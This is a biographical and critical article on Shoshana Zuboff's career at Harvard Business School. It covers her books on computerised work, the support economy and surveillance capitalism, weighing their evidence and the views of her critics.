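# Shoshana Zuboff: her career from Harvard Business School to critic of surveillance capitalism

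## Education and career at Harvard Business School

Shoshana Zuboff (born 18 November 1951) is an American social psychologist, author and professor emerita at Harvard Business School. She is best known for the idea of surveillance capitalism, her term for an economic order that takes private human experience as free raw material, turns it into data and sells predictions of behaviour. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) sets out the idea at length and argues that this order undermines personal autonomy and democracy, according to a summary in the Harvard Gazette (2019), the university's news service. Her 1988 book on computers at work drew on fieldwork in workplaces, her 2002 book on the future of the corporation drew on business history, and the 2019 book drew on company documents and interviews. She worked at the Business School from 1981 to 2004, and wrote the first two books while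 on its faculty and the third after leaving.

### Chicago, Harvard and B. F. Skinner

Zuboff earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Chicago and then a PhD in social psychology at Harvard. Social psychology studies how other people, groups and institutions affect what a person thinks, feels and does. Her 1980 thesis was titled *The Ego at Work: Psychological Development in an Organizational Context*. Her adviser was Herbert Kelman, who studied how people yield to influence.

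Descriptions of Zuboff's doctorate vary. The business journalist Andrea Gabor wrote in *Post-capitalism's Drop-out Prophet*, a 2004 profile in the management magazine strategy+business, that Zuboff studied the history of work. According to a later newspaper interview, she wrote about the Industrial Revolution. The thesis title suggests that its subject was how adults develop psychologically inside organisations, though it may well include some industrial history.

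The confusion may stem partly from Zuboff's time in Venezuela, where she worked for two years while researching the thesis. She was an organisational change consultant, someone hired to help staff adapt to new structures or technology, for CANTV, the national telephone company. She interviewed workers who had grown up in the rainforest and now had jobs in a modern city and bureaucracy. One man broke down as he told her how he had "buried the child of the rain forest" to work there. She told Gabor that the change was like living through "150 years of industrial revolution" in half a lifetime. The interviews were an important stimulus for her first book. They also fit the thesis title rather well, since they concern how an organisation affects the people who enter it.

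At Harvard she also came into contact with B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the twentieth century. Behaviourism is a school of psychology that explains what people and animals do by their surroundings and the consequences of their past actions, with little or no reference to thoughts, feelings or intentions. In Skinner's experiments, a pigeon that was rewarded for pecking a button pecked it more often, and he thought the same principle applied to people. According to the journal boundary 2, Skinner saw adjusting human behaviour as a matter of changing the environment through positive and negative stimuli. In his novel *Walden Two* (1948), he imagined a community that trained its citizens from birth to be altruistic. The ego, which Zuboff named in her thesis title, is the sort of inner entity that Skinner thought a science of behaviour could do without.

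It is less clear how close Zuboff and Skinner were. The left-wing journal New Left Review says she studied with him. In a passage that a reviewer quotes in Architexturez's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she mentions only conversations with him, which left her with "an indelible sense of fascination" for a view of human life "fundamentally different from my own". Since Kelman supervised her thesis, Skinner was probably a teacher she talked with and disagreed with. She continued to disagree with him in her later work. As New Left Review points out, her 1988 book already pictured computerised offices as a place where the behaviourist's ideal might come true, and her 2019 book returns to Skinner at length. The reviewer thinks that knowing his work so well gives her an advantage over other critics of technology.

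### Tenure and the endowed chair

Zuboff joined the Business School faculty in 1981. She had begun the ten-year research project for her first book in 1978, according to her profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The book came out in 1988, and Gabor reports that Harvard gave her tenure and an endowed chair because of it.

Tenure is a permanent academic post from which a university can dismiss a professor only for grave cause. It is usually defended as a protection for scholars who reach unpopular conclusions. The Business School's tenure process in the 1980s is on public record because Barbara Jackson, a marketing scholar, sued Harvard for sex discrimination after the school turned her down. Woodlock (1989), the federal judge in *Jackson v. Harvard University*, described the steps. A subcommittee reviewed the candidate's work and wrote a detailed report. The tenured professors discussed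 the case and took a preliminary vote, then a final one. The dean, John McArthur, decided whether to recommend the candidate to Harvard's president and governing bodies, and in practice his decision determined the outcome.

McArthur wanted a substantial majority of the tenured faculty in favor. Jackson had a slight majority in 1981 and a modest one in 1983. After the first vote, the dean relieved her of teaching so she could work on a project to answer the main complaint about her record, a lack of creativity. After the second, he offered her the customary final appointment, and she left. Woodlock found that her sex had played no part in the decision, but also that Harvard had destroyed documents a court had ordered it to produce. Zuboff's case came up a few years later, presumably under much the same procedure. A long, original book would have been a good answer to the objection that kept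 Jackson from getting tenure.

Zuboff was one of the first tenured women at the school, as short biographies such as *Shoshana Zuboff*, from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, usually note. When the finance scholar Carliss Baldwin received tenure in July 1987, she was the fourth woman ever to do so and one of three tenured women then teaching there, according to *B-School Tenures Its Fourth Woman Ever* in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. The first, Henrietta Larson, had gained tenure in 1961 and died in 1983. Baldwin attributed the shortage to how few women had entered graduate business studies fifteen years earlier.

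Harvard University made a timeline for its 375th anniversary in 2011 that lists the first five women to receive tenure in each of its schools. The Business School list includes Regina Herzlinger, Rosabeth Moss Kanter, Baldwin, Zuboff and Cynthia Montgomery, and the timeline mentions Larson separately. The research fields printed with the names are apparently in order of tenure, which would make Zuboff the fourth of the five, or the fifth woman ever if Larson is counted. Even if Montgomery received tenure before her, no more than five women held tenure at the school when Zuboff joined them.

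The exact year is harder to determine. It was almost certainly after July 1987, given the Crimson's count. The case rested on a book published in 1988, so the best guess is that year or soon after. She certainly had a senior post by 1996.

Zuboff held two endowed chairs, which are professorships funded by a permanent gift and usually named after the donor or someone the donor wished to honour. *The Emperor's New Information Economy* (1996), her essay in a conference volume, ends with a note that gives her title as Benjamin and Lilian Hertzberg Professor of Business Administration. When she retired in 2004, she was the Charles Edward Wilson Professor, the title that biographies now give. She therefore moved to the Wilson chair between 1996 and 2004, and the chair that her first book earned her was probably the Hertzberg.

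Two biographical notes call Zuboff "the youngest woman to receive an endowed chair". One is OECD's *Shoshana Zuboff*, written for an event of the intergovernmental economic organisation, and the other is *Shoshana Zuboff* from Worth, a magazine about wealth. Neither gives her age or the year, or specifies whether the comparison is with the Business School, with Harvard or with every university. The wording is identical, so both probably go back to a single note and should count as one piece of evidence. Harvard University's timeline does not mention this. The claim could be true of the Business School, since she was at most 45 when she held the Hertzberg chair and there were few women to compare her with, but it rests only on the biographical notes.

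### Consulting, Odyssey and retirement

Zuboff went on advising companies after Venezuela. In 1987 James Maxmin, an executive at the British electronics and music group Thorn EMI, hired her as a consultant. The two later married, and they wrote the 2002 book together. According to New Left Review, they also managed an e-commerce investment fund while they worked on it. Consulting gives scholars of organisations access to offices and factories that would otherwise be closed to them, but only at companies willing to pay for advice. These companies are often in the middle of some upheaval and may not resemble the rest.

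In 1993 Zuboff founded "Odyssey: School for the Second Half of Life", an executive education programme at Harvard, meaning a short, non-degree course for working managers. It ran for five weeks, on and off campus, and dealt with change in midlife. The financial journalist Sawers, in *Preparing for life, part 2*, describes an emotionally intensive series of residential workshops and lectures in which people tried to work out what they valued. Participants had to bring their spouses for the second week because, Zuboff told him, whoever they were going home to had to be part of the experience. New Left Review reports that one of the questions they considered was how much "net worth" was enough.

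The course drew on a theory of adult development, a subject Zuboff had specialised in since her twenties. Psychologists can say roughly what a child should be able to do at five or seven, but adults have no such timetable, and some reach 60 with the motives they had at 20. Zuboff told Sawers that change begins when an outside event, such as an illness in the family, a divorce or even the profitable sale of a business, makes old routines seem pointless. The event changes a person only if it requires more than their existing resources can supply, so that the old way of living breaks down before a new one is ready. The result need not be dramatic. One financier stayed in finance and set up a board that helped small municipal governments manage their budgets so that they could give more support to local schools.

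Odyssey soon became her main tie to the school. In April 1994 she appeared on the American breakfast television programme *Today* to discuss humane values in the corporation and the democratising influence of information technology. She later told Gabor that in the middle of the interview she realised she did not believe a word she was saying. She took a year's leave and moved with her family to a farm in Maine. For several years she commuted to Boston to teach, but by the late 1990s she was rarely on campus. She announced that she could no longer teach in the MBA programme, the school's main degree, because she regarded much of its curriculum as part of the problem. She told Gabor that expecting her to teach it was like "asking Galileo to teach that the sun revolves around the earth."

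Years later, she wrote in a HuffPost essay that she and Maxmin had moved because they wanted to raise their children on a farm, with small-town values. The two accounts are compatible, but the 1994 story alone makes the move seem more purely intellectual than it was.

For her last several years at Harvard, the school paid her a part-time salary for teaching Odyssey while she worked full time on the 2002 book. It was unusual for a tenured professor to teach only five weeks a year, and some colleagues resented it. Of the faculty members strategy+business contacted, only two had read the book and were willing to praise it. Two others attacked her off the record, though their remarks are evidence of little beyond bad feeling. One of them said he had not read the book and did not intend to.

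She retired in the summer of 2004, at 52. Harvard's news service and others add "emerita" to her title, meaning that she kept it after retiring. She is usually said to have led Odyssey for about twelve years, which would extend slightly past her retirement. At 54, she was preparing to launch a version of it in London with Praesta, an executive coaching firm.

### The 2009 fire and the Berkman Center

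Lightning struck Zuboff's farmhouse in Maine on a summer night in 2009. In her HuffPost essay, she writes that the bolt came through the kitchen window and knocked her to the floor, and that fifteen minutes later the family stood outside in the storm and watched the house burn. That morning she had finished work on a chapter titled "The Error of Predictability" for a new book. The title was her term for the tendency to act as though the near future will follow from the near past. She writes that she then made the error herself by closing bedroom doors to prevent smoke damage in a house that would soon be gone.

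The fire destroyed nearly all her scholarly work. On her Berkman Klein Center page, she lists the losses as the follow-up research to the 2002 book, a twenty-year project on adult development, three unfinished books and her library. The adult-development project is probably the worst loss for studying her ideas. It would have covered the Odyssey years and the hundreds of adults in crisis she says she worked with. Without it, her theory of midlife change rests mainly on what she has told interviewers, and readers cannot check it against her data.

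Zuboff then spent some years away from academic life while the family rebuilt. She returned to Harvard as a faculty associate of the Berkman Center for Internet and Society at Harvard Law School in 2014 and 2015. The center, now called the Berkman Klein Center, studies the internet and its effects on law and society. Her page there from early 2014 describes a planned book, with the working title *The Summons*, about what she calls information civilization and whether people would be the masters or the slaves of digital technology.

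## Two books on computers, work and business, 1988 and 2002

By her later account, Zuboff worked with linotype operators at the Washington Post in 1978 as they moved to computerised typesetting. A linotype machine casts each line of type in hot metal, and running one took a good deal of judgement. While there, she started a notebook that set her research agenda for years.

Three years later, in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, a working paper for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zuboff (1981) described Nellie Weymouth, an operator who had switched from a linotype machine to a computer terminal. Zuboff did not name the newspaper, but it was probably the Post. Weymouth and her colleagues spent their night shifts wondering how to bring the system down. Another operator used to see each line of type as soon as the machine made it, but now had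 no idea where the letters went.

The starting point may also have been a bank. According to *Aprender es la nueva forma de trabajar*, a Spanish-language interview with Zuboff, a Wall Street bank hired her after it had spent a fortune on computers for its staff and then seen productivity fall and errors multiply. Both stories may well be true, since the 1981 paper draws on banks as well as printers.

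Much of the trouble she found came from people trying to regain some control over their work. At a discount-store chain, a computer assigned accounts to bill collectors at random, and so fast that they could no longer get to know the debtors. Some collectors entered work they had not done, and their managers saw high productivity figures that the monthly revenues did not match. At a bank, none of twenty credit analysts had used a new system for routine calculations six months after it arrived. Zuboff also noted that terminals could record work second by second, so supervisors could watch people far more closely without standing over them. She expected that if designers carried on like this, a small managerial elite would do the thinking while everyone else did tightly controlled routine work. By 1988 she also had a more hopeful alternative.

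### In the Age of the Smart Machine

*In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), the book that earned her tenure, is a study of what happens to workers and managers when computers come between them and the things they work on. Zuboff observed and interviewed people in workplaces that had recently made this change. According to a short review in Publishers Weekly, she studied eight organisations, including a large drug company, a bank in Brazil and a telephone company in the Bell System. Several of her main cases were pulp and paper mills. Her website lists the kinds of work the book covers as office, factory, professional, executive and craft work.

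Zuboff counts ten years of work on *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), up to its publication. Publishers Weekly and a Los Angeles Times review both give five years, which probably refers to the main fieldwork.

The mills show most clearly what she meant. An operator in an older mill worked next to the pulp and judged it by its feel and smell. He might have been unable to explain how he knew a batch was wrong. After computerisation, he sat in a control room and had to judge the pulp from figures on screens. At the mill Zuboff calls Piney Wood, the control room had carpets, royal blue swivel chairs and screens set into polished oak cabinets.

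At first, many operators did not trust the figures. An odd reading could mean a problem with the pulp or a faulty sensor, and they could no longer put a hand in to check. Zuboff quotes workers who felt robbed of their senses. Once operators had worked out what each number referred to, they could compare several of them, infer what was happening in the process and decide what to do. Zuboff called this ability intellective skill. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, a later study of the book and its influence, lists the skill's three parts as abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. With enough practice it becomes second nature, as the old skill had been, and operators have attention to spare for improving the process.

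The same computer can change a job in two ways. A control computer that opens a valve when a reading drops automates a task the operator used to do by hand. It also stores the reading and the valve's movement, and over time these add up to a detailed record of the process that nobody had before. Zuboff coined the verb "informate" for this second effect, in which the computer turns the work itself into information that people can read and use.

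Informating depends on automation, but a company can automate without using the information it produces. It can install computers to save on wages, tell its operators to watch the screen and leave the record unread. It then loses the old craft knowledge and gains little new knowledge in return. Or it can train operators to interpret the record and let them act on what they find. Zuboff thought that learning would then become part of the job, and that what she called a division of learning would replace the division of labour.

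### Managers and the information panopticon

Managers had good reason to be nervous about this, because their authority rested partly on knowing things their subordinates did not. An operator who understood the data might ask questions his manager could not answer. At one mill, production workers could see the same cost figures as management and used them to make profitable changes to the process. Managers then resisted giving operators responsibility for the cost system. One worker remarked that the managers had a bigger job security problem than the operators, who at least had a union.

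This kind of distrust tends to reinforce itself. Managers limit what workers may decide because they do not think them capable, workers lose interest because they are not allowed to decide anything, and their loss of interest then seems to prove the managers right. Burton-Jones diagrammed the book's whole argument as a set of such loops because a simple chain of causes could not represent it.

Some managers used computer records to shore up their authority. Zuboff compared the result to the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in which an inspector in a central tower could look into any cell without the prisoners knowing when he was looking. In an information panopticon, the inspector need not be in the building, because the records show what everyone has done. Workers who expect a manager to read the figures may start to conform before anyone tells them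 to.

Some workers did not mind being monitored. One liked having an invisible foreman he could ignore until he needed him. Another called hourly monitoring "kind of scary", and many people fought back. Operators talked about making sure that a monitoring system would not work. Foremen altered the data when they did not trust their superiors to read it fairly. Senior managers kept treating the figures as fact, though many had reason to doubt them, so they knew less about the plant than they thought. This is the strongest part of the book's case against surveillance at work, because it gives even managers who care nothing for privacy a reason to avoid surveillance.

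The drug company had a milder version of the same problem. Its staff held informal discussions over the computer network, an early form of social media, and managers could read the written record. According to *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a critical review, when managers took part, staff treated every remark on the screen as policy or an order.

### What eight organisations can show

Close study of a few workplaces is a good way to find out how something happens. Zuboff could have learned from a survey that productivity had risen at the bill collectors' office, but probably not that some of the work was fictitious. She also found similar struggles in mills, banks and offices, which makes it less likely that they came from the habits of one industry.

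Her cases cannot show how common any of this was. She called part of her evidence "highly representative", but eight organisations that let a researcher in are not a random sample. Nearly everyone she interviewed had also just lived through the change. An operator who had handled pulp for twenty years would naturally miss touching it, but somebody hired straight into the control room might not. The sense of loss in the book may therefore be largely limited to one generation, while the conflict over who gets to use the data could continue long after it.

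The evidence is weakest for the hopeful half of Zuboff's theory. *I wouldn't bank on IT* points out that the computer systems ran into trouble even in her most promising cases. She could show workers learning from the data for a while and managers getting in their way, but she had no example of a company that had reorganised around informating and kept it up for years, so the benefits remained a reasonable guess.

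The same review objects that Zuboff explained managers' choices by their fear of looking ignorant or useless and separated her cases from their economic background. This is only partly fair. In passages that Burton-Jones collected, she wrote that managers could often justify new technology only by cutting labour, and that the value of informating depended on how much a company's market required it to learn and innovate. But economic pressure is mostly a background condition in her account, and interviews inside the firm are a poor way to find out how much it mattered compared with managers' pride.

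Later scholars of information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computers, admired the book but hardly ever tested it. Burton-Jones and his assistants examined 186 articles that cited it, published in nine leading journals up to 2011, and found that only 33 engaged with it in any detail. Almost half of the 186 mentioned informating, but far fewer dealt with the emotional strain on workers or the reasons managers felt threatened. Burton-Jones found one conceptual criticism and no empirical tests.

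Wanda Orlikowski criticized the book in 1991, writing that informating could just as easily increase control, though she conceded in a footnote that Zuboff's own cases showed this. In 1999 Daniel Robey and Marie-Claude Boudreau offered a reading that fits the cases better, blaming the book's readers instead. They argued that scholars kept citing it as evidence that computers expand workers' abilities, when its findings gave more support to the view that self-interested managers prevent this.

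Burton-Jones gives several reasons for the lack of tests, including the book's length, the difficulty of testing circular effects with standard statistics, and the fact that Zuboff did not take the work much further herself. He is an admirer and thinks the theory deserves more use, as does Jannis Kallinikos, an information systems scholar who is quoted at length on Zuboff's website and who thinks time has to some degree borne out her gloomier predictions. The book's high reputation is therefore good evidence that its concepts are useful, but much weaker evidence that its causal claims are true in general.

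### The Support Economy

Zuboff says on her Berkman Klein Center page that she turned to the history of capitalism because she had concluded that companies would keep using information for control, surveillance and cost-cutting unless the economy around them changed. *The Support Economy* (2002), which she wrote with James Maxmin, looks to the market for pressure on companies to change. According to her website, the idea was that managers had been able to suppress the effects of information among their employees, but would find this much harder among their customers.

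Maxmin had experience running large companies. Penguin Random House's page for *The Support Economy* lists Volvo's British business, Thorn Home Electronics and the clothing and furnishings company Laura Ashley. While writing the book, the couple managed an e-commerce investment fund, which gave them some knowledge of online business and a reason to hope that such business would do well.

Their argument begins with earlier changes in what people wanted to buy. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood and later the carmaker Henry Ford each noticed a demand that existing businesses had missed and built a new kind of company to meet it. Ford's became the large corporation, run by salaried managers and designed to make standard goods cheaply. It raised living standards, and over several generations its customers increasingly saw themselves as individuals with their own lives to plan. They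 wanted help with this from companies that still treated them as an anonymous mass.

Zuboff and Maxmin called the resulting frustration a transaction crisis. A company that seeks profit from each separate sale has reason to spend as little as possible on the customer before and after it. The call centre is the obvious example. *Support Economy* (2005), a favourable blog review, adds that staff suffer too, because employers claim to empower them and then set targets that leave them no room to help. Zuboff and Maxmin contrasted "transaction value", the profit from each separate sale, with "relationship value", the money a company could make by supporting the same person over a long period.

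Goldsmith (2003), reviewing *The Support Economy* in the Journal of Consumer Marketing, lists some of the evidence for the new individual: more home schooling, larger houses, people looking up their own medical information online and drivers who would rather not share a car. These suggest that many Americans wanted more control over their lives. They are weaker evidence that people would pay a company to help, and some have simpler explanations, since houses, for example, also get bigger when incomes rise.

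As a remedy, *The Support Economy* proposed distributed capitalism, an economy in which digital tools serve each individual's needs. Its first principle is that all value originates in individuals, because all the cash a business takes in comes from them. Companies would form federations, share computer systems to save money and compete to support households.

Zuboff and Maxmin invented a family, the Aceros, to show how this might work. Lillian is a librarian, Carlos is a software engineer, and they have two young children. One federation pays their bills and keeps their calendars. Another, GoldenApple, gives them a personal advocate named David, who knows them well enough to recommend films and helps with complicated purchases. GoldenApple aims to save a family 10 to 20 hours a week. David and his three partners look after 300 to 400 families.

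Four people working 40 hours a week have a total of 160 hours, or about half an hour per family, which leaves an advocate like David very little time for each. Almost all of the saving would therefore have to come from software and shared systems, with the advocate handling only the exceptions. That is not absurd, but it would have been difficult with the computers of 2002, and the Aceros are fictional, so their example cannot show that it would work.

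Zuboff and James Maxmin openly called *The Support Economy* "a theory of the future based on an analysis of the past". Business history can show that companies which once looked permanent gave way to others when demand changed, but not which kind of company will come next. Two famous successes are also weak evidence of a pattern, particularly when the book omits entrepreneurs who thought they had spotted a hidden demand and went bankrupt.

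### Lucas's objection and what digital firms became

In *The Surveillance Business*, an essay for New Left Review, Rob Lucas objects to how the book portrays consumers and entrepreneurs. Its consumers have desires that exist before businesses act on them, and its entrepreneurs are great men who see those desires and release them. Lucas calls the result "a management consultant's utopia" and thinks it amounts to giving everyone something like an executive's personal assistant.

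The first complaint is that businesses help to create the wants they serve, through advertising and the products they sell, so a company's success does not prove that it found a need that already existed. The second is that the focus on great entrepreneurs leaves out everybody else, above all the state. Later in the essay, Lucas argues that governments have usually led major technological change in America, including computing and networking, and that a history built around founders will miss this.

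A defender of the book could answer that it gives social causes for the change in consumers, such as the growing number of women in paid work, and that these do not depend on any one company's marketing. It is also hard to believe that businesses invented the wish for better service when customers can spend an hour on hold. This reply supports the diagnosis reasonably well but does little for the forecast, which still needs an entrepreneur to choose to serve the individual when there are other ways to make money.

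Zuboff developed the ideas and looked for that entrepreneur in a monthly column for the business magazine Fast Company from 2003 to 2005, and in a column for BusinessWeek from 2007 to 2009. According to Lucas, she presented Steve Jobs of Apple in her business writing as the "epochal leader" who could fix American capitalism. In 2008 she went to Silicon Valley to look for others who understood the crisis, and was disgusted to find people preoccupied with making money from advertising.

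As she and Maxmin had predicted, digital companies learned to tailor a service to each of many millions of people very cheaply. But Google and Facebook get almost all of their revenue from advertisers, as Lucas notes, whereas the first principle of distributed capitalism assumed that individuals would pay. GoldenApple would lose the Aceros' money if it stopped serving them well. A company funded by advertising has to keep people using its service, but its paying customers are other businesses, whose interests can differ from the users'. A few very large firms also came to own the wealth and the computer systems, which she and Maxmin had expected to spread among federations.

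The 1988 book was the better guide to this outcome. Zuboff had seen in the mills that people who control a new source of information tend to use it for their own purposes, and that the technology does little to prevent this. In 2002 she and Maxmin expected customers to succeed where employees had failed. Customers can take their money elsewhere, but that gives them little influence over a company whose service is free.

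She told the Harvard Gazette in 2019 that "certainly by 2007" she had understood that a new form of capitalism had overtaken the opportunity. Her activities at the time suggest that she changed her mind more slowly. She made her hopeful trip to Silicon Valley in 2008, and in September 2010 she was still making the case in "Creating Value in the Age of Distributed Capitalism", an article in the consulting firm McKinsey's journal.

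## The Age of Surveillance Capitalism and its critics

Zuboff tells a story from about 2007 that supports the date she gives for her change of mind. At a conference lunch, she asked Google executives how she could opt out of Google Earth. The room fell silent, and Marissa Mayer, then a vice president, asked whether she really wanted to get in the way of organising the world's information. In The Intercept's *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*, an interview about the 2019 book, Zuboff says it took her a few minutes to recognise Mayer's words as Google's mission statement.

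She has also given a statistical reason for singling out that year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *An awakening over data privacy* (2020), she told a Harvard audience that 1 per cent of the world's information was digital in 1986, 25 per cent in 2000 and 97 per cent in 2007.

In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long essay about Zuboff's work in the American magazine The Baffler, the technology critic Morozov (2019) quotes her as still writing in 2009 that Amazon, eBay and Apple were releasing "massive quantities of value" by giving people what they wanted. Perhaps she already distrusted Google but still hoped for better from the others.

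Zuboff's research for the new book began early in 2012, when she heard Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chair, say in a speech that the company did not sell people's data. She called data scientists she knew and asked how he could get away with saying so in public. She concluded that Google keeps the data and sells what it can work out from them.

### The essays and the term

In the summer of 2013, the German daily Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published the first in a series of essays by Zuboff. Edward Snowden had just revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting, and most critics of the technology companies were writing about privacy. Zuboff thought this focus missed the scale of the change. These companies made their money by collecting data, so asking Google to protect privacy was, she wrote, "like asking Henry Ford to make each Model T by hand".

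Zuboff first used the term "surveillance capitalism" in her September 2014 essay "A Digital Declaration". Many profiles credit her with coining it, but the American socialist magazine Monthly Review used it earlier. Its July and August 2014 issue opened with Foster and McChesney's *Surveillance Capitalism*, on the links between big business, the military and the internet. In *June 2018 (Volume 70, Number 2)* (2018), the magazine's editors complained that Zuboff had taken up the term without credit. They wrongly dated her first use to 2015, but the magazine's use still came before hers. She may have arrived at the term independently, since two writers could easily have combined the same two words in the year after Snowden's disclosures.

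In their version of surveillance capitalism, John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney traced a partnership between advertisers and the Pentagon back to the 1950s. Zuboff's version is narrower and begins with Google in 2001. The editors objected that she had separated surveillance from class and the military, a complaint that later critics of her book took further.

Zuboff's fullest early statement on surveillance capitalism was *Big Other* (2015), an article in the Journal of Information Technology. In it she compared Google's place in surveillance capitalism with that of General Motors in the age of the large managed corporation. She worked mainly from two articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, and examined their implications for the company's use of data. Her biographical notes say that the article won the International Conference on Information Systems Scholars' 2016 Best Paper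 Award. The journalist John Naughton, introducing his interview *The goal is to automate us* (2019), recalled that this article and a 2016 essay in a German newspaper had raised expectations of a larger work.

Zuboff had once planned to call the book *The Summons*, but by then its working title was *Master or Slave?* It came out in German in October 2018 and in English, as *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in January 2019, and was about 700 pages long.

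### From a search to a sale

A Google search for running shoes leaves a record of the words typed, the time, any spelling mistakes and the result clicked. In its first years, Google treated such records as waste. Then its engineers found that they could use them to improve the search engine, for example by learning which results people preferred. Zuboff does not object to this, because the users who supplied the data got a better service in return.

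The dot-com crash put pressure on Google to make money. From 2001 it began using its records about users to decide which advertisements to show each of them. Zuboff calls data kept for this purpose behavioural surplus, meaning data about users beyond what is needed to run or improve the service.

Google used the surplus to estimate how likely a person was to click on a given advertisement. In a simplified auction, one shoe shop offers a dollar for each click, and Google expects two searchers in a hundred to click on the shop's advertisement. Another shop offers 60 cents, but Google expects five in a hundred to click. A hundred searches would bring in two dollars from the first shop and three from the second, so Google earns more by showing the second shop's advertisement. The more accurate its estimates are, the more it earns. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion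 in 2004, when it sold shares to the public and outsiders could see how well the method worked.

Zuboff calls the estimates "prediction products" and says that companies trade them in "behavioural futures markets". The wording is partly figurative, since the shoe shop buys a place on the page and never sees the prediction on which the price depends. But it explains Schmidt's remark, and also why she rejects the saying that users of a free service are the product, since she sees them as the raw material.

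Zuboff argues that better predictions require more data, so companies looked for it beyond the search page, in phones, cars, thermostats and voice assistants. They also wanted more intimate data, such as tone of voice or facial expression. She concludes that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it, and she calls the gains from doing so economies of action.

One of Zuboff's main examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game from a company that started inside Google. Players walked the streets to catch imaginary creatures, and restaurants and shops paid for the game to bring people to them. Another example is an insurer that can shut down a car's engine when the driver misses a payment.

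These examples show companies using digital devices to change what people do, but they fit the theory loosely. The restaurant paid for visitors and did not need a forecast, and the insurer was enforcing a debt. The organisation scholar Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, found the move from prediction to control hard to accept for a similar reason. She could not tell who was producing what for whom, or how anyone would distinguish a person's original behaviour from modified behaviour. She asked, half seriously, whether Twitter, Google and Amazon had engineered her decision to review the book.

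### Instrumentarian power

Zuboff calls the resulting power "instrumentarian". It works by knowing and shaping behaviour through digital devices, and she distinguishes it from totalitarian power because many critics had invoked George Orwell's Big Brother. In her 2020 talk, she said instrumentarian power was "more likely to be toting a cappuccino than a gun". A totalitarian state uses terror and wants its subjects to believe in it, whereas a company with instrumentarian power does not care what people believe as long as they click, buy or turn up.

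Zuboff uses the name "Big Other" for the network of devices through which surveillance capitalism works. She sees in it the same indifference to people's thoughts and feelings that she had disliked in Skinner's behaviourism, and she presents it as his programme carried out with better technology. She thinks it threatens the "right to the future tense", people's ability to decide on their own future and act to bring it about. In her view, people who lose that ability also lose the independent judgement on which democracy depends.

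The distinction from totalitarianism is useful because someone watching for secret police would not notice commercial methods of influence, such as a well-timed "buy" button. It is less clear how the distinction applies to governments that use both methods. China's social credit system collects data on citizens and uses rewards and punishments. Lucas points out that Zuboff treats it in one place as the logical conclusion of surveillance capitalism and in another as barely relevant to her story, because it aims at social order and comes from a country that was never democratic.

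### Company documents and 52 interviews

Zuboff spent seven years on the research. She read patents, speeches, company policies and earnings call transcripts. Between 2012 and 2015 she also interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies, mostly in Silicon Valley. They had 586 years of experience between them, or about eleven each.

This material is good evidence of what companies wanted. Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, recalled that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and endanger the company's ability to gather data. Page even worried about a screen in the lobby that showed visitors what people were searching for. Edwards's first-hand account supports Zuboff's claim that Google preferred its users not to know about its data gathering.

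The book's account of Street View, Google's collection of street photographs, is also strong. Zuboff divides it into four stages: Google took the pictures without asking, people got used to them, the company made some concessions when authorities objected, and then it carried on in a slightly different form. Hafermalz thinks business schools could teach the case. She also notes that Germany resisted much harder than the United States, which suggests that the outcome depended on politics as well as the company's cunning.

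The same kinds of documents are poor evidence that the technology works. Patents describe what a company might like to do, and executives on earnings calls have good reason to sound confident. The data scientists Zuboff interviewed knew more, but they were describing their own work, and the interviews appear only occasionally in the book. One told her that his team was learning "how to write the music" and then letting the music make people dance. Another, at a drugstore chain, said his methods could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". The second remark is more informative, and the effect it describes would please marketers but leave 95 percent of people unaffected.

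Hafermalz wished that a computer scientist had annotated the claims Zuboff took from vendors' publicity. She also wanted the close observation found in the 1988 book, for which Zuboff had spent years visiting mills and offices. Google is unlikely to have let Zuboff do the same, so the lack of such observation reflects the subject as much as the author. But in the mills Zuboff could see operators ignoring, evading and falsifying the system. She had much less chance to see unexpected behavior among the people her 2019 book describes as herded and tuned.

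### Two Facebook experiments

The best measurements of influence in the book come from Facebook's own experiments. On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, the company showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote. It included a button marked "I Voted" and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues checked several million of these users against public voting records and published the results in Nature in 2012.

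Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw no message, or about four extra voters per thousand people. The message without the pictures made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated 340,000 extra votes in total, about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population, including votes from people who voted because a friend had seen the message.

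In the second experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 without telling them. Software classed posts as positive or negative by the words in them. Facebook then hid some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of their negative posts from another, and hid posts at random from comparison groups. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and very slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these differences was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a common measure of variation. The study measured only word use, so it cannot show whether people felt sadder or just changed their tone to match their friends' posts.

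Small effects can matter at this scale. If Facebook had shown the voting message only to supporters of one party, it might have decided a close race without anyone outside the company knowing. That would give the company serious power over elections, even though very few voters would have behaved differently.

But the experiments do not support claims of control, and they are weak evidence for the rest of the theory too. Facebook showed nearly everyone the same voting message and used a crude word count to choose which posts to hide, rather than predicting what each person would do and tailoring its approach. The results show that a large platform can influence people a little without their knowledge. Zuboff's account of behavioural surplus depends on years of accumulated personal data making that influence stronger, and the results leave open whether they do.

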